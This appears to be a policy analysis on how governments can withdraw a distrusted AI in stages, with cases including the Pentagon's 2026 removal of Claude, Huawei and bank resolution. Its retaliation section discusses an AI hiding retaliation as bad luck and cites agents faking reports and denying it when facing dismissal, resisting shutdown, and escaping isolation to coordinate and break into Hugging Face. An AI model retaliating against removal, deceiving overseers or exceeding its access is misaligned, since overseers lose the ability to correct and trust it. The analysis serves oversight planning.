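Other industries have long had more choices. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that operators can't just switch off a chemical plant, because an abrupt halt may release the heat and pressure that the running process controls. Trained operators shut it down in a fixed order. Even when an American court halts work at a dangerous workplace, the law requires the operator to stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

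### What each form of withdrawal changes

Staged withdrawal lowers the cost of removal, but the overseers pay for that with more months of whatever harm the AI is doing.

Withdrawing an AI one function at a time does not change how disruptive each removal is, but it keeps the most disruptive removals from blocking the easier ones. An AI that nobody dares to remove from ambulance dispatch can still be removed from licensing.

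Partial withdrawal reduces the AI's authority, often within days, and it can also show how well the AI does its job. A benefits agency could let staff decide when to demand more documents from 200 randomly chosen claimants with irregular earnings, and let the AI decide for another 200. If 10 people in the first group gave up their claims and 40 in the second did, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial would have revealed a harm that the agency's own two measures had hidden. If the groups did equally well, the overseers would have a reason to trust the AI more, though a system that recognised the trial might behave better while it lasted.

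AI can also be withdrawn in even smaller steps. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. For governments that rent a model, *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four measures a supplier should have procedures for: slowing requests, suspending one customer, retiring one version of a model with notice, and closing the whole platform. It finds that four suppliers offer these procedures in part.

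But engineers have to build a way to separate users or cases before anyone needs to withdraw an AI from only some of them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government. Similarly, an agency whose software could not separate claims with irregular earnings from other claims could not limit its AI to the others. Premise 5 would be true of that agency, although a few weeks of programming might make it false.

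### Huawei's equipment in British networks

The British government has used all three forms of withdrawal against a supplier it distrusted. In July 2020 it decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from 5G mobile networks. BT and Vodafone, two of the largest operators, had said they would need at least five years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. They had reason to overstate the difficulty, since they would have to do the work, but Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, also told Parliament that a shorter timetable meant a greater risk of disruption to mobile networks. He put the cost of the restrictions on Huawei at up to £2 billion (Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure*).

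The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) sets out the terms of the legal orders sent to 35 operators in October 2022. Operators could not install new Huawei equipment in 5G networks. They had to remove all Huawei equipment from sites important to national security by 28 January 2023, while it kept running elsewhere, and from 5G altogether by the end of 2027. The withdrawal from the full-fibre access network was partial, with Huawei limited to 35%.

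Before the orders took effect, the government postponed two interim deadlines because a small number of operators might otherwise have had outages. It moved the deadline for the 35% limit from July to October 2023, and the deadline for removal from the network core from January to December 2023. It did not change the final deadline.

Huawei's position in the networks therefore gained it more than seven years but did not stop the government from ordering its equipment removed. The government could wait because it feared what the equipment might make possible later, but a benefits AI that drives claimants away does harm every month until it is removed.

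### Licensing now, payments and ambulances in a year

In the three-function example, removing the AI everywhere at once would cause a loss of 95 units to avoid an expected harm of 45. The next table adds a year's preparation, in which the overseers train staff and test software for the two functions where removal would cause the most loss. These figures are also invented.

| Function | Cost of removal now | Cost after a year's preparation | Expected harm over three years | Expected harm in the year of waiting |
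|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 5 | not needed | 15 | none |
| Emergency response | 30 | 8 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Payments | 60 | 12 | 20 | 6.7 |

The overseers can take the AI out of licensing today. Even a minister who looked only 18 months ahead would accept a loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 7.5. The overseers would still have to deal with tasks the AI had already scheduled, which, as Perez notes, remain after a system is halted. If the AI had queued 3,000 licence suspensions for Monday, somebody would have to cancel them.

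A year later, overseers who again look three years ahead would lose 12 to avoid 20 by removing the AI from payments, and lose 8 to avoid 10 by removing it from emergency response. Both removals are now worthwhile, so the threat to carry them out is credible.

Over the four years from today, the staged plan causes 35 units of harm: 5 for licensing, 10 for the two functions together during the year of waiting, and 20 for the two later removals. Keeping the AI everywhere for those four years would cause 60 units, and an immediate shutdown would cause 95.

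The case for removing the AI from emergency response is fragile, though. If the overseers count only the three years from today, one of which is spent waiting, removal would cost 8 units and avoid only 6.7, so they would leave the AI in place. Removing it from payments would still be narrowly worthwhile, costing 12 and avoiding 13.3. Because preparation also costs money, the plan is worth starting on the four-year count only if preparation costs less than 8 units for payments and less than 2 for emergency response. Once the overseers have spent that money, they can't recover it, so it no longer affects whether they would go through with the removal. Preparation therefore makes the threat more believable even if it wasn't worth the money.

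The overseers should remove the AI at once from every function where the harm avoided exceeds the cost of removal. In the others, they should keep preparing as long as another month of preparation lowers that cost by more than the harm the AI does in that month. In payments, waiting a year lowers the cost by 48 units and allows 6.7 units of harm, so the overseers should wait. Removing the AI today would make sense only if they expected about seven times as much harm.

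If one team has to prepare both substitutes one after the other, it should start with the function that has the highest ratio of monthly harm to preparation time. Suppose that the AI does twice as much harm per month through payments as through emergency response, but a substitute for payments takes twelve months to prepare and substitute dispatchers take only four. The team should then prepare the dispatchers first. In that order, the AI does 10 units of harm before it is removed from both functions, compared with 11.1 in the reverse order.

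All of this assumes that the overseers can separate the functions, which they can't do if the same AI runs an identity layer that all three need.

### People, simple software or another model

How much harm withdrawal still does after preparation depends on what replaces the AI. Trained people are the substitute least likely to share its fault, but they usually take the longest to put in place, and the AI may still influence how they work. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that an organisation does not regain its lost skills by removing an AI, and that staff may go on using the AI's categories and thresholds as informal good practice. The evidence for the second point is thin. One of Frimpong's two cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped after it had learned to mark down women, and Frimpong concedes that nobody has documented how the tool affected hiring there afterwards. The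 mechanism is still plausible. If a benefits office's AI had always sent claimants with irregular earnings four requests for documents, new caseworkers who learned the job from its old files might do the same.

Simple rule-based software can be ready sooner, and an auditor can read every rule in it. It suits payments, where most of the work is repetition. It can't judge whether two people form one household, so difficult cases would be left for someone else to decide. It also depends on the records it starts from, so a program that repeated last month's payments would repeat the AI's mistakes, and people who had already given up their claims would get nothing. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning system from 2013 to 2019 to pick out applications for fraud checks, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Frimpong reports that in 2021, after the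 system was no longer in use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The 15 units of harm that overseers avoid by removing the AI from licensing are future harm only, and repairing past harm would be a further expense.

An agency that asks AI to write the replacement software may bring back some of the risk. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Letting five of them vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent programs.

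Another company's AI model is likely to be the fastest substitute, since it can take on every kind of case once engineers connect it. But it might share the fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models from rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would make them look more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree with each other more than with the truth, especially if they are large or come from the same company.

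Choosing a replacement model carefully can somewhat reduce the chance that it repeats the old model's errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten sets of test questions. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the most possible. They also ran each pair's answers to other questions through a compression program, which can shrink two texts further if they share patterns. The pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 on average and the least similar scored 0.086, about half as much but still above chance. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139), so an agency that picked a replacement because it gave different advice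 might not reduce shared errors at all.

These numbers depend on what researchers count as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that this choice, and the choice of models and questions to compare, can drastically change conclusions about how alike models are. More importantly, all these studies measure wrong answers, and two models could make the same arithmetic mistakes without having the same aims.

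In the benefits example, the fault came from the agency's two measures, and a new model tuned on them could learn the same fault, regardless of who made it. If the overseers became certain that the AI was misaligned, they would expect 150 units of harm over three years from keeping it. A replacement with an independent 30% chance of being misaligned would reduce the expected harm to 45 units. If the replacement had an 80% chance because it had learned from the same measures, the expected harm would fall only to 120 units. The agency should therefore change its measures before replacing the model.

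A mixture of replacements will often work best. Simple software could repeat the undisputed payments while staff handled the disputed claims and another model sorted the post. Perez proposes that during an interruption, essential services should owe the public a defined minimum, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments, rather than their previous level of service. If that minimum is lower, people and simple software can reach it sooner, and the agency has less need for a second AI.

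### If the AI retaliates

An AI removed from licensing would still run payments and ambulances, and it could retaliate by making those services worse. The overseers gain 10 units by removing the AI from licensing, so starting there is worthwhile only if the expected damage from retaliation, *r*, is below 10. A one in three chance of retaliation that did 30 units of damage would cancel the gain.

This would require the copies that run payments to learn what had happened to the copy in licensing. Cutting the links between agencies may not keep them from finding out. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how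 the test was scored, so the incident is evidence that isolated agents can coordinate, but not that they would defend one another.

Openly retaliating for the loss of its smallest function would be a poor strategy for the AI because, like an open threat, it is evidence of misalignment. Suppose the retaliation raised the expected harm from keeping the AI to 70 in payments and 35 in emergency response, its two remaining functions. The overseers would lose less by removing it, 60 in payments and 30 in emergency response, so they could credibly remove it from both at once.

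These figures assume the overseers are almost certain that the system is misaligned. When the probability of misalignment was 30%, the harms were 20 and 10. Complete certainty would raise them to about 67 and 33. To reach the figures used here, the overseers would also have to think that a misaligned system does 5% more harm than they had assumed, which is reasonable if they have just seen it delay ambulances. If they were only 80% sure and had not changed their view of the yearly harm, they would expect harms of 53 and 27 and would still hold back, because the threshold is 90%.

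A cleverer system would retaliate in ways that look like bad luck. If every ambulance left 20 seconds late, the delay would look like the result of a busy month, and the overseers' estimate would stay at 30%. Perez describes a study by Yida Lu and colleagues in which AI agents running a company's finances and facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied having done so. The overseers could look for hidden retaliation by taking the AI out of licensing in different regions on randomly chosen dates and checking whether ambulances slowed down after each removal. They would need response times from the crews, since the AI's own records might be false.

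Nobody knows how likely retaliation is. In a set of realistic, harmless scenarios by Chen Chen and colleagues, which Perez also cites, resisting shutdown was among the least common motives for misbehaviour, at about 16%, compared with 26% for saving effort. The much higher rates in other experiments come from scenarios that put the models under heavy pressure. A schedule for removing an AI from every service it runs would also put it under some pressure.

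The prospect of losing its remaining functions also restrains the AI less as the withdrawal nears its end. An AI that ran only payments, and knew it would lose them next month, would have nothing left to protect. The overseers could reduce the danger by removing the last two functions on the same day. If the dispatchers were ready a year before the payments staff, making them wait would cause 3.3 units of harm, so the delay would make sense only if the overseers expected the retaliation to cause more.

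### Warning, speed and delay

To make the overseers give up on removing it from payments, an AI or supplier would have to use the year's notice to raise the cost of the later removal from 12 to more than 20. In emergency response, it would only have to raise the cost from 8 to more than 10. The overseers can protect these margins by combining the forms of withdrawal. On the first day, they can remove the AI's access to the fallback, the training material and the staff rota while it continues to dispatch ambulances. They can also ask it to help with the transition to its replacement. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* defines a well-behaved system partly by its offer of such help, although a system trying to delay its removal might make the same offer.

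The overseers will also be tempted to reverse a step when the new staff struggle. Gruetzemacher argues that when an AI works against its overseers, each measure should stay in force until they have verified that the threat is gone, because relaxing it early restores the original danger. A benefits agency would therefore assign more staff to a backlog, or accept it for a while, instead of handing it back to the AI.

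To withdraw an AI in stages, overseers need to know roughly how much harm it does each month, and that harm may be hidden. Automatic monitoring can catch some of it. Perez cites a monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori that detected 95% of agents' violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. But the monitor looked only for violations, and an AI that wears claimants down with lawful requests commits none. The comparison of two random groups of claimants would be more useful there, because it doesn't depend on defining a violation.

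Harm may also come too fast for a scheduled withdrawal. Barnett warns that there may be no clear signal before governments lose the ability to restrain AI, and therefore recommends acting early. In the example, removing the AI from payments and emergency response today would do 60 units more harm than waiting a year. If waiting carried a 0.6% chance of a permanent loss of 10,000 units, the expected loss from waiting would also be 60, and the overseers should not wait if the chance were any higher. But a 0.6% chance would also raise the expected harm of keeping the AI everywhere from 45 to 105, which is more than the 95 units of harm from a shutdown. A danger large enough to rule out the slow plan would therefore make the threat of immediate shutdown credible, if the overseers knew about the danger.

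Political delay is more ordinary and probably more likely. Each step hurts somebody who can complain, such as an applicant who used to get a licence in minutes and now waits three weeks, while the people who benefit may not know that the AI was harming them. The British government eased two of the Huawei deadlines, and the Pentagon's deadlines for removing Claude slipped too. The last users can also be slow to move even when nobody objects. Openreach, which runs most of Britain's telephone lines, is to switch off the old analogue network on 31 January 2027. Six months before that date, 1.5 million lines had still not moved to the digital service (Jackson 2026, *Openreach Warn 1.5 million UK Analogue Phone Lines Yet to Make Digital*), so the companies would have had to move 250,000 a month to finish on time. The telecoms minister has asked BT, Virgin Media and Kcom to make sure the shutdown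 is safe, according to Telecompaper's *UK Weekly*. Keeping old telephone lines longer does no harm, but in the example, every extra year with the AI in payments and emergency response adds 10 units of harm. Overseers who published that figure would at least show the public how much harm a postponement does.

The withdrawal may also stop after licensing. Ministers could announce that they had brought the AI under control, although two thirds of the expected harm would remain. Even after the year's preparation, a minister with an 18-month horizon would have no reason to continue. Withdrawing the AI from payments would lose her 12 to avoid an expected harm of 10, and withdrawing it from emergency response would lose her 8 to avoid 5. Removing licensing, the easy function, also makes a complete shutdown less credible, because the overseers would now lose 90 to avoid 30, instead of 95 to avoid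 45. An AI that cared mainly about payments might give up licensing gladly.

### When the leverage survives

If preparation works as in the example, the AI's leverage delays its removal by about a year in payments and emergency response, and not at all in licensing. The leverage lasts longer if preparation fails to bring the cost of removal below the harm. In payments, this would happen if the cost were still above 20 after all the training and testing, perhaps because the only available substitute is another model with the same fault. The leverage also lasts if the overseers never begin to prepare, which might happen if they look only as far as the next election.

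The AI can also retain the licensing function if the functions depend on a layer it runs, or if the overseers expect hidden retaliation to do damage greater than 10. Hidden retaliation protects the AI better than open retaliation because the overseers suffer the damage without becoming surer that the AI is misaligned. Hidden retaliation would be much harder to use as leverage if an agency measured ambulance response times itself and kept its own count of claimants who gave up.

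## The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's AI model, Claude, from its classified systems in stages, and used it in a war before the removal was complete. The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over a contract, and nobody alleged that Claude had aims of its own. Even so, this is the closest real case of a government withdrawing an AI model that its staff had come to rely on.

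### Two contract limits and two rulings

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed adding it to GenAI.mil, its main AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not address what AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the two limits left large grey areas and that the military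 could not negotiate each use with a supplier.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a legal label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Forcing the company to supply Claude made sense only if the military could not do without it, in which case declaring the company a risk did not make sense.

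Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that already used them, and Hegseth announced the designation. The government carried out its threat to drop Claude, so the threat was credible in Schelling's sense. It still didn't work, because Anthropic preferred losing the contracts to removing the limits.

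The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied the first law. On 25 September, a federal appeals court hearing the case under the second law upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

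The two rulings reached opposite conclusions about the label, but neither required the military to keep Claude. Lin's order of 26 March suspended the government's measures but expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. Her final order also left it free to do so, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. The withdrawal therefore continued during the litigation.

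### What Claude did in Maven and elsewhere

The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find and rank targets. Palantir integrated Claude into the system in 2024, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Futurism's *Killer Claude*. The military mainly used Claude to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns in them and summarise the results, a source told CBS News for *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Pentagon staff also used a related tool, Claude Code, to write software.

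Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, who said the deployed model was more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. However, the Washington Post's sources said Maven produced exact coordinates for strikes and ranked them by importance.

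Both descriptions can be true, because a person still had to approve each strike. It is less clear how much that person decided. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that American forces were processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the war against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people shared this work, and Montgomery was describing AI in general, so the figure does not measure how much the military relied on Claude.

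The war began just after the ban. Press reports collected in Malwarebytes' *Pentagon ditches Anthropic AI over security risk and OpenAI takes over* (2026) describe US Central Command using Claude for intelligence assessment and target analysis within hours of Trump's order. A senior defence official had already told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". The same official promised to make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing the Pentagon's hand, and seems to have been angry enough to accept the disruption.

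Civilian agencies moved much faster, presumably because they had built less around Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of the ban, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models left a week later. But on 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the Pentagon would need more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, so even within one system, some users could give it up long before others.

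### How the deadline moved

In a memo dated 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, implemented the ban by giving the armed forces and their contractors 180 days to remove all Anthropic products. She restarted the 180-day period in a second memo in April.

| Order | Deadline | Days after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August | 181 |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 2 September | 187 |
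| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 29 September | 214 |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compares the two memos and finds them almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Lin had suspended that designation a week earlier, so Davies probably reissued the order to comply with the injunction. If so, a lawsuit caused 27 of the 33 days of delay in the deadline, rather than difficulty replacing the model.

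Passing the order down took even more time. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days after Davies's second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors another 49 days later, on 9 July, when 98 of the 180 days had gone. The laboratory wanted the work done by 1 September to leave time for paperwork, so a contractor that first heard of the order on 9 July had 54 days, though some had evidently heard earlier. A government that estimated its replacement time from the engineering alone would miss these kinds of delays.

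Davies also allowed exemptions, which only she could grant, for "mission-critical activities" where "no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. But *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that she told officials to give priority to removing Claude from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. The systems from which the Pentagon most wanted to remove Claude were therefore also among the most likely to qualify for an exemption. This is a small example of the argument about empty threats, since the Pentagon would not promise to remove a model it distrusted from work that nothing else could do.

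### Spreadsheets, hidden copies and reluctant staff

An official told Air Force Times that staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some tasks Claude had done, such as searching large data sets. This was slower, but people still knew how to do the work because Claude had been in use for only about two years. Other staff lost automated tools they had built themselves. Maven also contained many prompts and workflows that people had created with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model.

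Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies buy parts of their products from one another, so a firm may not know that an application it uses sends queries to an Anthropic model. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that contractors might also struggle to ensure that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. Contractors still had to certify full compliance. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. An agency that removed a benefits AI would likewise have to decide what to do about the years of letters, rules and case notes the AI had written.

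Staff also slowed the withdrawal. A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle, which was reasonable at the time. Lin later ruled for Anthropic, and the administration was still divided in early September, when a Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). People who expect a withdrawal to be reversed have little reason to hurry, and some have reason to keep the old system ready.

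Estimates of how hard it would be to replace Claude varied widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence contractor, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The estimates differed because the source was considering only the model, while Saunders included everything that had to pass a security review before use on a classified network. The Pentagon actually took about seven months.

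### Had Maven already moved?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, gave the fullest official account on 10 September. He told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete, that all the work in Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, officials said the use of Claude had ended.

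The BBC's sources contradicted Michael about Maven, saying that Claude was still in use there in late September. Michael had written the memo that justified blacklisting Anthropic, so he had a reason to present the withdrawal as quick and painless. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and any who liked Claude might have wanted to give the opposite impression. On 8 June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If none of them had entered Maven by then, any switch from Claude there was at most three months old when Michael spoke.

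The two accounts may also describe different things. Palantir could have switched most users to new models while some older workflows still used Claude. In that case "all" was an exaggeration, but most of Maven had moved. The 90% figure is also ambiguous because Michael did not specify whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If the remaining 10% included targeting work in Maven, the Pentagon was still using Claude where it was hardest to replace.

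It is also hard to tell how well the replacements worked. Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. In the spring, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Kahn worried that people who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones.

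### The fear of a supplier's veto

The government feared that Anthropic could exploit the military's reliance on Claude. Michael warned in a memo of 2 March that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought somebody had crossed its red lines. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

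The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and cannot see what users ask it. Nor can the company technically enforce its two limits. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before approving. In court, the government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down mid-war and argued instead that future models might contain hidden flaws. Judge Lin noted that the same could be true of any supplier's model.

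This arrangement probably helped the Pentagon remove Claude at its own pace. If the military had rented the model over the internet, an angry supplier could have cut off access on the first day of the war, turning a planned withdrawal into a shutdown. Anthropic instead repeatedly offered to help with the transition, though Trump also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful.

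But a supplier can have leverage without a switch, because it can refuse to provide the next model. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really believe the company would sabotage its product. The message would also be consistent with the department wanting to keep Claude because it was using it in a war. In April, while the rest of the Defense Department was removing an older Anthropic model, news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, had begun using the company's new Mythos model. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access to the model's successor in June.

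### Why the Pentagon could afford to wait

The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude shows that an institution can sometimes remove an AI it depends on. The withdrawal began in the first days of a war, even though the Pentagon's own staff called Claude the best model available. Claude's role in Maven kept it in use for some months longer but did not win Anthropic any change in the contract terms.

This was much easier than removing an AI administration would be, partly because rival companies were ready from the start. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, and by 1 May the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven companies, as Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. If the move took seven months when another model could do similar work, an agency that had to recruit and train caseworkers would probably take longer.

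Claude did not resist its removal. It had little opportunity to, since it answered people's requests and controlled neither the weapons nor the timetable. The resistance came from users who did not want to lose it. An AI that already ran payments and staff rotas could make removal over the same seven months much harder.

The Pentagon distrusted the company, but officials evidently did not think Claude's summaries were doing harm each day, since they used them to help choose targets. Waiting therefore seemed to carry little risk. If they had believed the model was quietly steering them towards the wrong targets, they would have found another seven months of using it intolerable.

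The removal affected Pentagon staff before the public. When analysts went back to spreadsheets, no pensioner missed a payment, and few voters would have noticed. Hegseth could accept lost productivity inside his own department more easily than a minister could accept a month without benefit payments.

Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". His reason, that any supplier might fall behind its competitors, did not depend on the quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon now has several models, but it increasingly runs them inside one system, Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). This may make it easier to change the model inside Maven, but if the Pentagon fell out with Palantir, it would have fewer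 older systems to go back to.

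## Arrangements that make withdrawal possible

When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it was relying on a single AI supplier. Emil Michael said in May 2026 that he could not simply "turn on a few other models", because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work (Defense One, 2026). If the Pentagon had done that work before the quarrel, it could have replaced Anthropic faster. Governments can prepare in many such ways, but some need the provider's help, which a misaligned AI or an unwilling supplier might not give.

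### Closing a bank while its services continue

Governments have prepared most thoroughly for the failure of large banks. *Switzerland's "too big to fail" regime for banks*, a page by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, calls a bank systemically important if it performs "indispensable functions", such as payments, that nobody else could take over in the short term. This is nearly the same idea as an uncovered gap. In 2011 the G20 countries endorsed an international standard for "resolution", which means managing a bank's failure so that its vital services continue while its shareholders and creditors bear the losses.

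The bank and the authorities first work out which functions the economy needs and which staff, computers and suppliers those functions rely on. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, asks for an up-to-date map of these links in its *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024). It also asks for contracts that stop suppliers from leaving just because the bank has entered resolution, as long as they are still paid. The authorities then write a resolution plan, often called a living will.

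The law lets the authorities carry out the plan without the consent of the bank, its shareholders or its creditors. They can dismiss the managers, run the bank themselves or move its business to a temporary "bridge" bank. The largest banks must also have issued enough debt for the authorities to turn into shares in a "bail-in", which restores a bank's capital at its lenders' expense.

These powers worked on three American regional banks in 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank, which lost more than $40 billion of deposits by the end of 9 March and was about to lose another $100 billion. The authorities had little information from earlier planning, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), but they resolved all three without rescuing shareholders or unsecured creditors. They also needed a new central bank lending programme and, for two of the banks, an exception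 to the usual limits on protecting depositors.

Credit Suisse was a harder test because it was one of about 30 banks whose failure could disrupt the world's financial system. FINMA had been preparing since the summer of 2022. It had cut the time it needed to resolve the bank to five days, down from seven to ten, and was ready by Sunday 19 March 2023. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders, replaced the management and turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, a very high level.

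The Swiss government instead arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in loans, and the government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that winding the bank up was legally possible but that in practice "the economic damage would be considerable" (Mollman, 2023, *The ‘too big to fail’ regime for banks just doesn’t work*).

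The Financial Stability Board concluded that its standard was sound because the Swiss had a workable alternative to selling Credit Suisse to UBS, which was to put the bank into resolution. But the Board was judging its own standard, and ministers might not choose a plan just because it is workable. Still, FINMA said it would have carried out the resolution that Sunday if the sale had fallen through. The threat of resolution was therefore probably credible as a last resort, though less so while a buyer was available. Credit Suisse had already rejected an offer of about $1 billion from UBS, even though resolution would have left its shareholders with nothing. Its board may have doubted that the government would go through with resolution.

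Ministers may also have overestimated the damage. Most of the people a Swiss expert group interviewed thought the risk of a global financial crisis was considerably less serious than the finance ministry and the central bank did. No bank of this kind had ever gone through a bail-in, so past experience couldn't settle the question.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) proposes more demanding resolution plans, earlier intervention by FINMA and fines for banks that do not comply. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) still lists funding and cross-border bail-ins as problems.

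Resolution works well against owners who resist, since the law doesn't require their consent and the bank's staff and computers can work for new managers. But the Financial Stability Board says its arrangements for shared services suit transactional work such as IT, and not services that involve taking risks or making strategic judgements. An AI administration does both routine work and work that requires judgement. A government could take over its payment runs much as it would a bank's, but would need somebody else to decide disputed claims.

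### Exit plans that depend on the supplier

After Carillion collapsed, the British government began asking its suppliers for resolution plans. The Cabinet Office's *Resolution Planning Guidance Note* (2021) applies to new central government contracts that are critical or worth more than £10 million a year. Within 40 days of the contract taking effect, the supplier must explain how the service would continue if the supplier became insolvent. Within three months it must also provide an exit plan, with the information needed to move the work to another company or back into government. For critical contracts, the public body also writes its own contingency plan. The UK government's *Call-Off Schedule 24 (Corporate Resolution Planning)* (2025), a set of model contract terms, also requires suppliers to provide resolution information.

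These rules would have helped officials in 2017, when Carillion produced no meaningful plan. They would help less against a healthy supplier that wanted to stay. A company with a credit rating of AA- or higher normally doesn't have to explain how its corporate group fits together or how its services would survive the failure of its parent. Several of the largest technology companies have ratings that high. The exemption makes sense for insolvency, but a credit rating doesn't measure whether an AI is misaligned.

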